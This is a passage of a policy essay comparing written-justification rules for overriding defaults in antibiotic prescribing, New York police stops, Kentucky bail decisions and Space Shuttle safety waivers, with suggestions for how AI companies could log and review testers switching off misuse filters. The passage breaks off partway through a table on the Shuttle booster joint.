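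The average reason was 29 characters long, about the length of "short course for acute pain". Most reasons were of three kinds. Many were a diagnosis or symptom, sometimes a single word such as "anxiety". Others gave context, for example that the patient had taken the drug for years or had already tried something else. The third kind noted a conversation with the patient, and one of these read only "discussed".

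Some of the doctors' reasons were boilerplate, most commonly a version of "benefits outweigh risk", which would fit any prescription. But a short or common reason can still be informative. One doctor justified an opioid with "migraine unresponsive to triptans, nsaids", which a colleague could quickly check against the patient's record.

Three physicians rated every reason for clinical appropriateness on a nine-point scale. Their first scores differed enough that they had to discuss 70% of the reasons. They did not see the rest of the record, and in the end they classed 65% of the reasons as uncertain, meaning that the text alone did not show whether the decision was good or bad. For example, a doctor might type "acute pain" after examining a broken wrist or after giving in to a persistent patient.

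Doctors also often skipped the box, entering a reason after 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the alerts about risky medicines and only 21% of the alerts about tests. Some of the remaining alerts may have led doctors to cancel the order, in which case they didn't need to give a reason.

### The cases that never reach the box

Such a prompt can change what doctors do even when the texts are this poor, probably because it works mainly by leading them not to prescribe, which leaves no text behind. At the final rates in the antibiotic trial, 1,000 visits would produce about 142 inappropriate prescriptions in the control practices and 61 in the justification practices. An auditor who read the reasons for those 61 might find them thin and conclude that the rule was useless. The file would not include the 81 avoided prescriptions, which are the best evidence that the rule worked.

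Some of them presumably disappeared when a doctor saw the message and cancelled the order, but that may be the less common route. In the opioid trial, Kraemer and colleagues found that doctors went ahead after 88.1% of alerts and opened the list of alternatives after only 3%. By the time the message appears, the doctor has chosen a drug and may have promised it to the patient. In the laboratory, people who had already committed themselves to a position tended to defend it, and a doctor with a half-completed order is in much the same situation.

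A doctor who has seen the prompt before knows, before ordering anything for the next patient, that an antibiotic will require an explanation, and can steer the conversation towards rest and fluids. *A Qualitative Description* similarly suggests that an alert is unlikely to change the current order but could influence orders for future patients. Such anticipation would also explain why the effect faded once doctors learned that the box was gone.

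One difficulty with this account is that if the weak cases drop out, the reasons given in the remaining ones should look better. The pilots had no comparison that could show whether they did. Doctors with good reasons may also not spell them out because the details are elsewhere in the record. Poor entries therefore do not show that a requirement has failed, and an organisation that judges its override form only by reading them could easily abolish a form that works.

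It could also keep a form that does nothing, since a useless form would also produce poor texts. The only way to tell a useful form from a useless one is to compare how often people depart from the default with and without the form.

### Warnings that doctors stop reading

Prescribing software also warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, excessive doses and medicines that are risky for older people. Doctors override many of these warnings. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see many warnings, most of them irrelevant, stop paying attention to any of them.

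Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, studied drug warnings at NYU Langone, a New York health system. The warnings appeared when doctors ordered or renewed diabetes drugs for patients aged 75 or over whose treatment did not follow the guidelines. A pilot at two clinics had improved compliance by about 5 points, but a randomised trial across the system found no significant effect after 6, 12 or 18 months.

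Doctors could explain themselves in a comment, but comments were optional and anyone was unlikely to notice a missing one. The warnings appeared 66,634 times between 2016 and 2023 and drew 764 comments, about 1%. Most comments were objections. In 308, doctors disagreed with the guideline, and in 203 they complained that the warning did not fit their work, for instance because another doctor managed the patient's diabetes.

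The odds that doctors acted on a warning were also about 32% lower when others appeared during the same visit. The number of warnings may not be the whole cause, because patients who set off several tend to have complicated cases and their doctors tend to be short of time. Still, it is plausible that doctors respond less to each warning when there are more of them, and they would likewise respond less to a box asking for a reason.

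A high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. If 95 of every 100 warnings are wrong, a doctor who overrides 95 of them may be doing an excellent job. But a doctor who has typed "benefits outweigh risk" beside many false alarms is likely to type it out of habit beside a real one, and nobody reading the log could tell which warning was real.

The antibiotic prompt avoided most of this because it was rare and covered only one kind of drug and a short list of diagnoses. In the pilot, each clinician prescribed antibiotics for respiratory illnesses of every kind about 27 times a year, so even if all of them had triggered the prompt, a clinician would have seen it about once every two weeks. Researchers are now trying to make opioid prompts more selective as well. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) is the plan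 for a trial in which doctors must justify an opioid only when the patient is at elevated risk and the prescription is new, high-dose or combined with a benzodiazepine sedative.

Written reasons can reduce false alarms if someone reads them. In the testing pilot, some doctors justified a PSA or urine test with a history or symptom that would have suppressed the alert if it had been entered in the right part of the record. *A Qualitative Description* recommends reading the reasons when a new alert starts, so that the organisation can correct its triggers. If many doctors give the same good reason, the rule is wrong, and the organisation should fix it rather than ask for better explanations.

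### From the clinic to an AI company

An AI company could immediately adopt the practice of flagging blank justifications. If a tester switches off a misuse filter without giving a reason, the test report could say so where colleagues will see it. This would take almost no effort and delay nobody, though the evidence that this particular detail helps is only suggestive.

The antibiotic trial is most relevant to overrides that are occasional and optional. A doctor who cancels an antibiotic order can still treat the patient and saves a little time, but a tester who leaves an AI filter on may be unable to run the test, and so will write a long justification if required. The requirement would probably deter fewer overrides in testing, and a larger share of those it deterred would be legitimate. For safeguards that people override many times a day, such as an AI agent's requests for permission,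 the ignored drug warnings are a better guide than the antibiotic trial.

Doctors also had a guideline that their colleagues accepted, so a bad reason was easy to recognise and embarrassing to sign. Few AI companies have an equally settled view of when a filter may be turned off. Without one, a tester can write "needed for testing" without risking anyone's disapproval. These companies may therefore benefit more from writing a guideline than from designing the justification form.

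The next doctor to treat the patient might also read the record to find out why the last one had prescribed an antibiotic. A log of safeguard overrides has no such reader unless the company arranges for one. The company could put the reason for each override where the next engineer on the project needs it, for example beside the setting that is switched off.

A company would also have to record test runs in which the safeguard stayed on, which it probably does not do already. The antibiotic researchers counted every visit for a cold, including those where the doctor prescribed nothing, whereas a log of override requests contains only the equivalent of the prescriptions. With the fuller data, the company could introduce the form in some teams before others and compare them, to avoid mistaking a general decline in overrides for an effect of the form.

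Losses are harder to count, but the antibiotic pilot had a way to look for them. A physician reviewed patients who had gone home without an antibiotic and returned within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection, to judge whether an antibiotic would have helped at the first visit. The reviewer did not know which interventions the clinician had received. A company could similarly review tests that people abandoned or ran with the filter on, to judge whether a properly justified override would have revealed a dangerous behaviour.

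## New York police officers who must explain street stops

A police officer who stops someone on suspicion of carrying a weapon usually learns within minutes whether the suspicion was right. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics and testers who switch off filters rarely find out so quickly. New York's records of street stops are therefore an unusual chance to check whether requiring a written justification prevents careless stops in particular or just reduces the number of stops.

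The safety default here is to leave people alone, and a stop overrides it. Under *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 Supreme Court case, American police may briefly detain someone only if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning they can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. To frisk the person, or pat down their clothes for weapons, an officer must also reasonably suspect that they are armed and dangerous. The law therefore already requires a reason for every stop, but for years the New York Police Department (NYPD) let officers give that reason by ticking boxes.

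### Ticking "furtive movements"

Officers recorded each stop on a form called the UF-250, which listed reasons they could select, such as "furtive movements" and "high crime area". Floyd v. City of New York, a class action heard by a federal judge, concerned 4.4 million of these stops made from January 2004 to June 2012. In over 80% of them, the person stopped was Black or Hispanic.

Scheindlin (2013), in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, ruled that the city had violated the Constitution. Officers had ticked "high crime area" on about 55% of stop forms and "furtive movements" on about 42%. The first applies to everyone in a neighbourhood, and the second could mean almost anything. The share of forms that failed to name a specific suspected crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009.

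In 88% of the stops, officers neither arrested the person nor issued a summons, and only 1.5% of frisks produced a weapon. Even "suspicious bulge", the most concrete-sounding reason, was a poor predictor of a weapon. Officers ticked it on about 10% of forms but seized weapons in only a little over 1% of stops. Even if every one of those weapons had caused a suspicious bulge, about eight in nine bulges would have been something else.

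The boxes also made bad stops hard to identify afterwards. *Second Supplemental Report*, Fagan's analysis for the plaintiffs, sorted stops by whether the ticked reasons could justify them. It did not count a stop as apparently unjustified if the officer had ticked only "furtive movements" and "high crime area". Scheindlin concluded that at least 200,000 stops lacked reasonable suspicion and that the real number was probably far higher, partly because this method was so generous to officers.

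### The order of March 2013

For ten years, the plaintiffs had been asking for a narrative section on the form. They asked again in a court brief on 4 March 2013, shortly before the trial. The next day, the NYPD's chief of patrol, James Hall, ordered officers to write down in detail why they had made each stop, photocopy the entry and hand it to a supervisor after the shift.

The order moved the department from a menu of reasons to written explanations that a designated supervisor would read. Officers were already supposed to write the details of each stop in their notebooks, so the new formal requirement was the supervisor's review. But the plaintiffs argued that audits showed officers often did not write down these details, and the order probably made them write more, since a supervisor would notice a missing photocopy.

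Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* uses nearly 3.2 million stops from 2008 to 2015 to measure what changed after the order. In about 830,000 of them, the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon. The study's main measure is the hit rate, the share of these stops in which the officer found a weapon, most often a knife. The hit rate averaged about 3.5% before the order and had barely changed for years.

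The method, an interrupted time series, looks for a sudden jump at a known date. In its simple linear form, the model is

weapon = α + τ × memo + β₁ × days + β₂ × (memo × days) + error

Here "weapon" is 1 if the stop produced a weapon and 0 if not, "days" counts the days before or after the order, and "memo" is 0 before the order and 1 from then on. The two β terms allow the hit rate to change at different speeds before and after the order, and τ is the jump on the day of the order after accounting for those trends.

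Mummolo estimated the jump in many ways, and most estimates lay between 1 and 5 percentage points. The lower end is more believable, because the 5-point estimate compares averages before and after the order and so includes the effects of everything else that changed up to 2015. When the statistical method set the time window, at about 186 days, the estimated jump was 1.7 points. That would mean officers found a weapon in about one stop in 19, up from one in 29.

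The hit rate rose because officers made fewer weapon stops. They made roughly 30 to 120 fewer a day, depending on the model, although the smallest estimates could be due to chance. The number of weapons found did not clearly change. If that number stayed the same while the hit rate rose from 3.5% to 5.2%, officers must have cut weapon stops by about a third, and almost all of the stops they no longer made would have turned up no weapon.

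A good justification rule should produce this kind of selective fall, which the antibiotic trials could not show so directly. A hit rate is only a rough measure of care, since an officer can have good grounds for suspicion and still be wrong. But the share of all stops that ended in arrest also rose in most of Mummolo's estimates, so the improvement was probably not limited to weapon stops.

The estimated improvement was larger in whiter neighbourhoods and low-crime precincts, but these estimates were imprecise. Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the racial gap in hit rates.

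### What the officers said

In early 2015, Mummolo interviewed six officers by phone. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Another said that supervisors were looking for a reason to penalise officers, and a third said, "We need to protect ourselves." Some officers responded by avoiding stops unless they saw something highly incriminating. They still had a strong incentive to make promising stops, because taking an illegal gun off the street is among the most prestigious things a New York officer can do.

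The six people who were willing to talk about this controversial policy are not a representative sample, they were recalling events from two years before, and they did not all agree. Still, their account fits the timing, because stops fell at once, before officers could have learned much from writing narratives and before supervisors could have punished many of them. Expecting someone to read the narratives seems to have been enough to reduce stops. Officers wrote each narrative only after the stop, but like the doctors' prompt, it could still influence the next decision.

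The nuisance of writing and photocopying an entry could also have contributed. Officers might put up with it when they think they will probably find a gun, but not when they think it unlikely. If the paperwork had deterred good and bad stops equally, officers would have found fewer weapons, which did not clearly happen. But if officers weighed the paperwork against the chance of finding a weapon, the effect would look much like that of accountability in these data.

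### Did the order cause the change?

Fagan's monthly figures show that stops rose steadily until March 2012 and then fell steeply, so officers had already been making fewer stops for a year by March 2013. If making fewer stops automatically meant dropping the worst ones, the hit rate should have risen in 2012 as well, but it stayed about the same. This is good evidence that something more than a general decline in stops happened in March 2013.

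The trial is harder to rule out as an explanation. Hall testified that the order's timing was a coincidence and that he had modelled it on a memo used in part of Queens earlier that year. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer called it "gamesmanship pure and simple". The order's suddenness makes its effect easier to measure, because officers had little chance to change their behaviour in advance. When Mummolo compared only the days just before and after the order, every estimate was still positive, though many were too imprecise to be convincing on their own.

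However, the trial opened later that month, so all but the shortest of these comparisons cover part of it. Officers may also have taken the memo more seriously because their department was about to defend itself in court, so the same memo might have had less effect without a trial approaching.

Officers could also have improved the hit rate on paper, for example by relabeling a weapon stop that found nothing as a stop for some other crime. Mummolo found little sign of this. Recorded stops fell for every type of suspected crime. Moving failed weapon stops into other categories would have lowered the rate at which officers found weapons in those stops, but that rate did not drop. Stops for other crimes also did not start to resemble weapon stops in details such as the location or the person's age.

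Officers could also make a stop, find nothing and file no report. This is a more serious problem, because it would produce the pattern seen in the data, with fewer recorded stops and the same number of weapons. Mummolo argues that hiding a stop was riskier than reporting a fruitless one. A person who felt mistreated by a uniformed officer could identify the officer and complain, and an investigator would then find the report missing. The hit rate rose just as much among officers in uniform, who made about 70% of the stops.

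Hidden stops could explain the whole jump only if officers had started hiding about a third of their weapon stops almost overnight. That seems unlikely, but they could easily explain part of the jump. The NYPD did not pilot body cameras until 2017, so nobody can compare the 2013 reports with footage.

The duration of the order's effect is also unknown. The hit rate stayed high and kept rising until the end of 2015, but by then the city had lost the Floyd case and had a new mayor and police commissioner. The number of weapons found also fell in those later years. The order may have contributed to that fall by preventing some useful stops along with the useless ones. Mummolo found no jump in homicides when the order took effect.

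### Stops without a report

Scheindlin's ruling led to an independent monitor who reports to the court on the NYPD's stops. Body cameras now show how often officers leave stops undocumented. In *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk* (Denerstein, 2025), retired judges watched footage from two months of 2022. They counted a person as stopped if at least two judges agreed that a reasonable person would not have felt free to leave.

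In encounters that officers themselves labelled or reported as stops, 365 of the 1,569 people stopped (23%) had no report. For three-quarters of the 365, at least one officer had labelled the video as a stop, but nobody filed a report on anyone in it. Officers trying to hide a stop would be unlikely to label it as one, so much of the missing reporting was probably neglect. The judges also found the unreported stops lawful about as often as the reported ones (71% against 72%).

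Deliberate concealment would more likely appear among the encounters that officers labelled as casual questioning. In a sample of 622 of these, the judges found an unreported stop in 3%, or only about 20 cases. Officers recorded about 200,000 such encounters in the two months, so the missing stops probably ran into thousands, compared with 3,398 encounters in the group that officers had labelled or reported as stops. Some of the officers who left stops unreported may have honestly believed that the person was free to leave.

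Reporting has improved since then. The NYPD Monitor estimates on its website that officers failed to report 40% of stops in 2022 and 18% in 2025, or over 5,500 stops in 2025. Denerstein (2026), in *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices*, also gives 18% for the last quarter of 2025, but that figure is based on only 38 stops, 7 of which went unreported. All these figures leave out stops that officers made with their cameras off.

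Finding unreported stops requires watching a lot of video, but software can narrow the search. *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) describes models trained on transcripts of body-camera footage. The models distinguished unreported stops from genuine low-level encounters 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too inaccurate to discipline anyone but accurate enough to choose which videos to watch. In the monitor's own sample, the quarter of videos the models ranked as most suspicious contained over half of the unreported stops.

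The Stanford researchers also found that officers were more likely to mention "the reason" for a stop, or tell people whether they were free to go, when they later filed a proper report. In unreported stops, people objected more often and officers asked about searches more indirectly. Perhaps officers who know they will write an explanation also give one on the street, or careful officers do both.

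### From a ticked bulge to a written one

Officers now write a narrative on every stop report they file, and many of the narratives have become boilerplate. In *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor*, Denerstein (2026) examined three kinds of specialised unit that use unmarked cars to look for guns and other crime. Officers in these units often reported a "rectangular bulge", an L-shaped object or a straight edge like the barrel of a gun.

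On 7 January 2025, for example, two officers on the same team reported stops 18 minutes apart. Each described an object "at least 3 inches long and dense" that weighed down the person's clothes, and each cited training and experience as reasons to suspect a gun. One person had no weapon and the other had a toy pistol. The same supervisor reviewed both reports.

Officers keep using such phrases because they satisfy the legal test. A bulge that looks like a gun is a good reason to stop someone, and video may not show it clearly enough to prove the officer wrong. The monitor's team accepts the written account unless it clearly conflicts with the video. In 2025, the team judged 309 of these units' self-initiated weapon stops to be lawful, but only 27 of them led to a weapons arrest.

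Even so, the written narratives are better than the checkboxes. If two officers independently describe the same three-inch object in the same words, an auditor has a reason to look at the footage. Repeated ticks beside "suspicious bulge" prove nothing, because the form supplies the wording.

The supervisors who read officers' explanations are now the weaker part of the system. The officers Mummolo interviewed thought that supervisors were examining their stops closely, but today's supervisors approve almost every stop. Denerstein's snapshot of the last quarter of 2025 compares four sets of reviewers.

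| Share judged unlawful | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court monitor | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| NYPD central audit section | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Commands checking themselves | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| Officer's own supervisor | 2% | 8% | 8% |

The supervisors found the fewest problems in every column. They work with the officers every day, and an officer told Mummolo that bosses judge units by how many gun arrests they make. That gives a supervisor an incentive like that of the manager in the laboratory section who wants the filter off by Friday. The monitor's reviewers may be a little too strict because they know from the video when a search found nothing, but that hindsight is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

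The central auditors did not always read the reports either. From March 2023, they missed every stop by one citywide team. A reorganisation in September 2025 left similar teams out of their audits as well, and the department did not correct this until March 2026. Officers on these teams kept filing reports throughout.

The NYPD has mostly responded to unlawful stops with more training, which NYPD Monitor's *26th Monitor Report* (2025) calls ineffective. Since January 2024, it has also made precinct commanders explain their units' unlawful and unreported stops at regular meetings. The *Monitors 2025 End of Year Report* (2026) argues that the department will never comply fully unless commanders and supervisors face consequences as well as officers. This is plausible because a supervisor who risks nothing by approving a bad stop has little reason to read the officer's narrative closely.

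### Lessons for an override log

An AI company can prevent undocumented overrides more easily than a police department can prevent undocumented stops. An officer can stop someone without filling in a form, but software can keep a filter on until the tester submits one. Where that is impractical, the company can start from an independent record, as the monitor does with footage. It would list every test that ran without the filter, then look for the matching justification. Starting from the justifications would miss the overrides that have none, which are the ones that matter most.

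The company needs such a record more than the police do, because people outside the team may not notice that a filter was off. A person stopped by an officer knows about it and can complain, which is part of Mummolo's argument that uniformed officers did not hide many stops.

The hit rate is also worth copying. It can be measured because an officer has to name a suspected crime, and the stop either confirms it or doesn't. An override form could ask what the tester expects to learn with the filter off that they could not learn with it on, and after a few months the company could count how often testers learned it. A low rate would not prove carelessness, since a good safety test often finds nothing, but a team whose predictions never come true should probably run more of its tests with the filter on.

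New York's experience is weaker evidence that the writing itself matters. The 2013 order strengthened the duty to write and added a new reader at the same time, and no group of officers had to write narratives that nobody would read. The interviews suggest that the reader mattered more. A company could test this by setting the same writing requirement for every team, sending the forms from only half of them to a named reviewer, and comparing how often each half switches the filter off. It would also need an outsider to re-check a random sample of the approvals, as the monitor does in New York, in case the reviewer has stopped reading.

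## Kentucky judges who must give reasons for departing from a bail default

New York's supervisors approved almost every stop, but the city had at least assigned someone to read the officers' explanations. Kentucky's rule for bail judges was weaker. A 2011 law, House Bill 463 (HB 463), made release without money bail the default for most defendants and required judges to give a reason for departing from it, but a few words were enough. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the state's risk scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

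Money bail is a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail before trial. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail even though they have not been convicted. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

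Kentucky judges make bail decisions in a few minutes, usually by phone. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and calls the judge. In 2011 the score came from twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and not having a settled, verified address added two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the score.

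Kentucky had scored defendants in some form since 1976, and HB 463 added defaults based on the score. From 8 June 2011, the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without money bail, and there was no default for high-risk defendants.

### How much of a reason judges had to give

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, says that judges can deviate from the default but "must give reason". In practice, a judge only had to say something like "flight risk" to the pretrial officer on the phone, according to Albright (2024) in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The judge did not have to write anything, so this was a spoken version of the free-text box.

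The source of the duty to give reasons is unclear. *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes that created the default, does not require judges to give a reason for departing from it. It requires a written order only when a judge refuses a different benefit, a credit of $100 towards bail for each day in jail. The duty may come from another provision of HB 463, which was about 150 pages long, or from how the courts applied the law.

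The same section also gave judges an easy way around the default. It tied release to the defendant's risk and did not mention the score, although a later version required courts to consider it. A judge who said "flight risk" was therefore denying that the default applied, in the words of the legal test, rather than justifying an exception. A more useful rule would have required a fact that somebody could check, such as two missed court dates in the past year.

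For some drug charges, the Kentucky Revised Statutes set a separate default of release, and a judge who refuses release must document the reasons in a written order. Comparing these cases with similar ones in which a spoken phrase is enough could help show whether putting the reasons in writing matters. The comparison would be imperfect because judges may see drug defendants differently.

### A rise in release that faded

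Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, published the first study of the law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018. Like Mummolo's study of New York, it used an interrupted time series. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

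The law had much less effect on how many people got out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the overall release rate rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Many of the people now released without paying would presumably have paid and left anyway. Counting only decisions about money bail would therefore overstate the law's effect on releases.

The effect of Kentucky's rule shrank while the rule was still in force, whereas the antibiotic prompt stopped working after researchers removed it. The most likely explanation for the decline in Kentucky is that judges learned that nothing happened when they overrode the default. However, some of the decline may have had other causes. Kentucky switched to a different scoring system in July 2013, and interrupted time series estimates become less reliable further from the date the rule took effect.

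Stevenson and Doleac found that the median Kentucky judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The rate was similarly high in Harris County, Texas, where, according to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that local judges departed from officials' release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

Some of these overrides must have come from disagreement with the default rather than carelessness. The default of release without money bail covered 90% of cases, but before the law judges had released only 32% of defendants that way. The legislature was asking judges to nearly triple a practice that many of them thought risky. To match what they were already doing, it would have had to set the cut-off at a score of about 4 instead of 14.

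A researcher could identify judges who override the default carelessly by taking each judge's release rate, working out which defendants the risk score would have released at that same rate, and comparing how often the two groups missed court or were rearrested. A judge whose overrides draw on real knowledge of the defendants should do better than the score. The judges' stated reasons don't help with this, because careful and careless judges can both cite "flight risk".

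### The score, the default and the reason

HB 463 created the default, required judges to give a reason for departing from it, and made them consider a score they had previously been free to ignore, all at the same time. Albright tried to isolate the effect of the default, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same.

Albright mainly compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the first gets the default. The two groups also differ in their label (moderate or high), and people with 14 points more often have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap between the groups before the law from the gap after it.

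| Gap in release without money bail (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk over high risk: label and default differ | 6.1 | 13.7 | 7.6 |
| Low risk over moderate risk: only the label differs | 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.6 |

The second row checks whether judges were already using the risk score before the law made them consider it in June 2011. If they had been ignoring it, the gap between low and moderate risk should have grown a lot that month. It hardly grew, and Albright infers that judges had already been using the score in about 81% of cases (6.7 divided by 8.3). Correcting for the other 19% reduces the effect of the default from 7.6 percentage points to 6.2. That is still large for defendants near the cut-off, since only 16% of those with a score of 14 avoided money bail. A revised version, Albright (2025), puts the relative increase in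 defendants avoiding money bail at 30% to 40%.

A simpler, more persuasive test is limited to defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. A "low risk" rating gave the judge no new information about them, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Risk scores can also have an effect of their own. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared defendants booked just before and just after another court system adopted a score, and found that those booked after were more likely to be released without paying bail. Kentucky judges already had scores before the bail default was introduced, so Albright could study the default's effect separately.

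Albright explains the effect of the default by blame. Suppose money bail leads to detention with probability *P*(detained), at a cost to the judge of *C*(detained). Release without it leads to a new arrest or a missed court date with probability *P*(misconduct), at a cost of *C*(misconduct). The judge then sets money bail when

*P*(detained) × *C*(detained) < *P*(misconduct) × *C*(misconduct)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that money bail leads to detention half the time and that the judge fears blame for a released defendant's crime five times as much as blame for a detention. The judge will set money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the judge can shift half of the blame for a crime to the legislature, the threshold rises to 20%, and more defendants go home.

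Having to give a reason would add a little effort to the left side of this inequality and push judges in the same direction. The requirement took effect with the default and applied to the same defendants, so neither Albright nor Stevenson can separate their effects. Albright credits the recommendation, which is probably right, since saying two words on the phone takes almost no effort. But some judges may have disliked saying "flight risk" to an officer who had just read out a low score, and that reluctance would look the same in the data.

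### Who got the override

Albright estimates that the law raised release without money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Judges therefore still overrode the default in more than half of these cases. The increase was larger for white defendants (17.5 points) than for Black defendants (9.4 points).

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with the same score received similar decisions. Afterwards, among those who qualified for the default, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail even if every judge had followed the default. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

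Most of the racial difference came from variation between judges. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response to the default was about 4 points weaker. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

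Albright's earlier analysis, which covered only men but went back to 2009, found that the gap among moderate-risk defendants remained even within decisions made by the same judge in the same month. The evidence that individual judges treated similar defendants differently is therefore mixed, but the evidence that the law widened the statewide gap is fairly strong.

Albright suggests that elected judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover. Whatever the cause, release rates varied widely by county. In 2018, according to *Justice on a Budget*, 17% of defendants in Boyd County were released without money bail, compared with 65% in Lawrence County.

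A reviewer reading the reasons one by one would have missed the inequality, because "flight risk" is an acceptable reason for detaining a defendant of either race. It only shows up when someone compares how often judges override the default for Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

### Whether release is the safer default

People disagree about whether releasing a defendant is the safe choice, though everyone agrees that a useless antibiotic is bad for the patient. Release spares the defendant a needless stay in jail but exposes others to the risk of a new crime, so a judge who overrides Kentucky's default may sincerely believe that overriding it is the safer choice.

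The evidence suggests that releasing defendants does modest harm. Kentucky later began releasing some defendants automatically, without waiting for a judge. In a separate study, Albright (2025) found that this programme cut the time people spent in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, with no significant effect on rearrests. Sloan and colleagues found no increase in violent reoffending after the adoption of a risk score, but some signs of a small increase in non-violent offences.

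Judges also see only their mistaken releases, because nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone knows who released him, so judges who override the default are protecting themselves. A brief reason that nobody reads does nothing to offset that incentive.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

An AI tester's incentives are partly the reverse of a Kentucky judge's. Switching off a misuse filter looks bad if something goes wrong, so a tester with an equally weak form might override less readily than a judge. But a tester who leaves the filter on and misses a deadline will face complaints, while the harm from an unnecessary override may never be discovered. Where deadlines are the stronger pressure, Kentucky's experience is a reasonable guide to the effect of requiring a two-word reason that nobody reads.

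The default protected judges who followed it from blame, and this may be the most useful idea to borrow. A company could promise to blame the policy rather than the tester if a test runs late because the filter stayed on. This takes less work than reviewing every form, and unlike a longer form, it does not burden people who have good reasons for an override.

An evaluation of Kentucky's bail reform six months after HB 463 would have found a clear success, but one in 2016 would have found less than half that effect. A company should therefore track its override rate for as long as the rule exists, and separately for each team. If two teams run tests of similar risk and one switches the filter off three times as often, the company should find out why, even if every logged reason looks fine.

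## Safety waivers in the Space Shuttle programme

The Space Shuttle programme required more justification for an exception than Kentucky's bail system, where a judge could set aside the default with two words on the phone. Before a Shuttle flew with a part that broke the programme's safety rules, engineers wrote a technical argument for using the part, and several levels of managers signed it. NASA still lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, to hazards that it had examined and accepted in writing.

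Most of the evidence comes from accident investigators, who studied these decisions because something had failed and who knew the outcome. Their reports can show how a written waiver goes wrong, but not how often this happens.

### How NASA accepted a dangerous part

The safety default was a 1977 design rule that required every shuttle subsystem, with a few exceptions, to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still get home after a failure. Engineers worked out the worst that could happen if each part failed. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and "Criticality 1R" if that would happen only when its backup failed too. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), a part that was not fail-safe counted as Criticality 1 and needed a waiver.

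Each of these parts went on a Critical Items List with a "rationale for retention", which explained why the shuttle could fly with the part anyway. The waiver covered every later flight.

The National Research Council's audit, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), found that the engineers who designed a part usually wrote its rationale and tended to argue that the design was safe. NASA had no formal criteria for accepting or rejecting a waiver. In the meetings the auditors watched, a waiver was apparently approved unless someone asked for further work.

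### The booster joint

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of steel segments made by Thiokol. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, the second as a backup. Tests in 1977 showed that ignition pressure bent the joint open, which could leave the second ring too loose to seal. NASA kept listing the joint as having a backup until December 1982, when it changed the rating to Criticality 1.

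The joint now needed a waiver, and Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a detailed rationale for keeping it. He cited eight test firings and five shuttle flights without a leak, and 1,076 successful tests of joints from the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket. But a manager could have checked every figure without noticing what the National Research Council found missing: important differences between the two rockets' joints, a failure in a pressure test, and the damage that hot gas had done to an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight.

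Michael Weeks signed the waiver for NASA headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Rogers Commission that NASA had approved it so that the launch could go ahead, but Weeks denied this. Some of the managers involved still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases. No one had to defend that assumption because the waiver did not include it.

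Nobody updated the rationale either, although O-ring damage became common. Managers instead gave new reasons at the reviews before each launch.

| Date | Problem | Recorded reason for flying |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal | Successful tests and flights, and the Titan's record |
| March 1984 | Hot gas had eroded O-rings on the previous flight | Erosion should not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
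| February 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring after the coldest launch so far | "Limited exposure and redundancy", with a reference to the 1984 review |
| July 1985 | A first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | A leak check at higher pressure would catch a bad ring |

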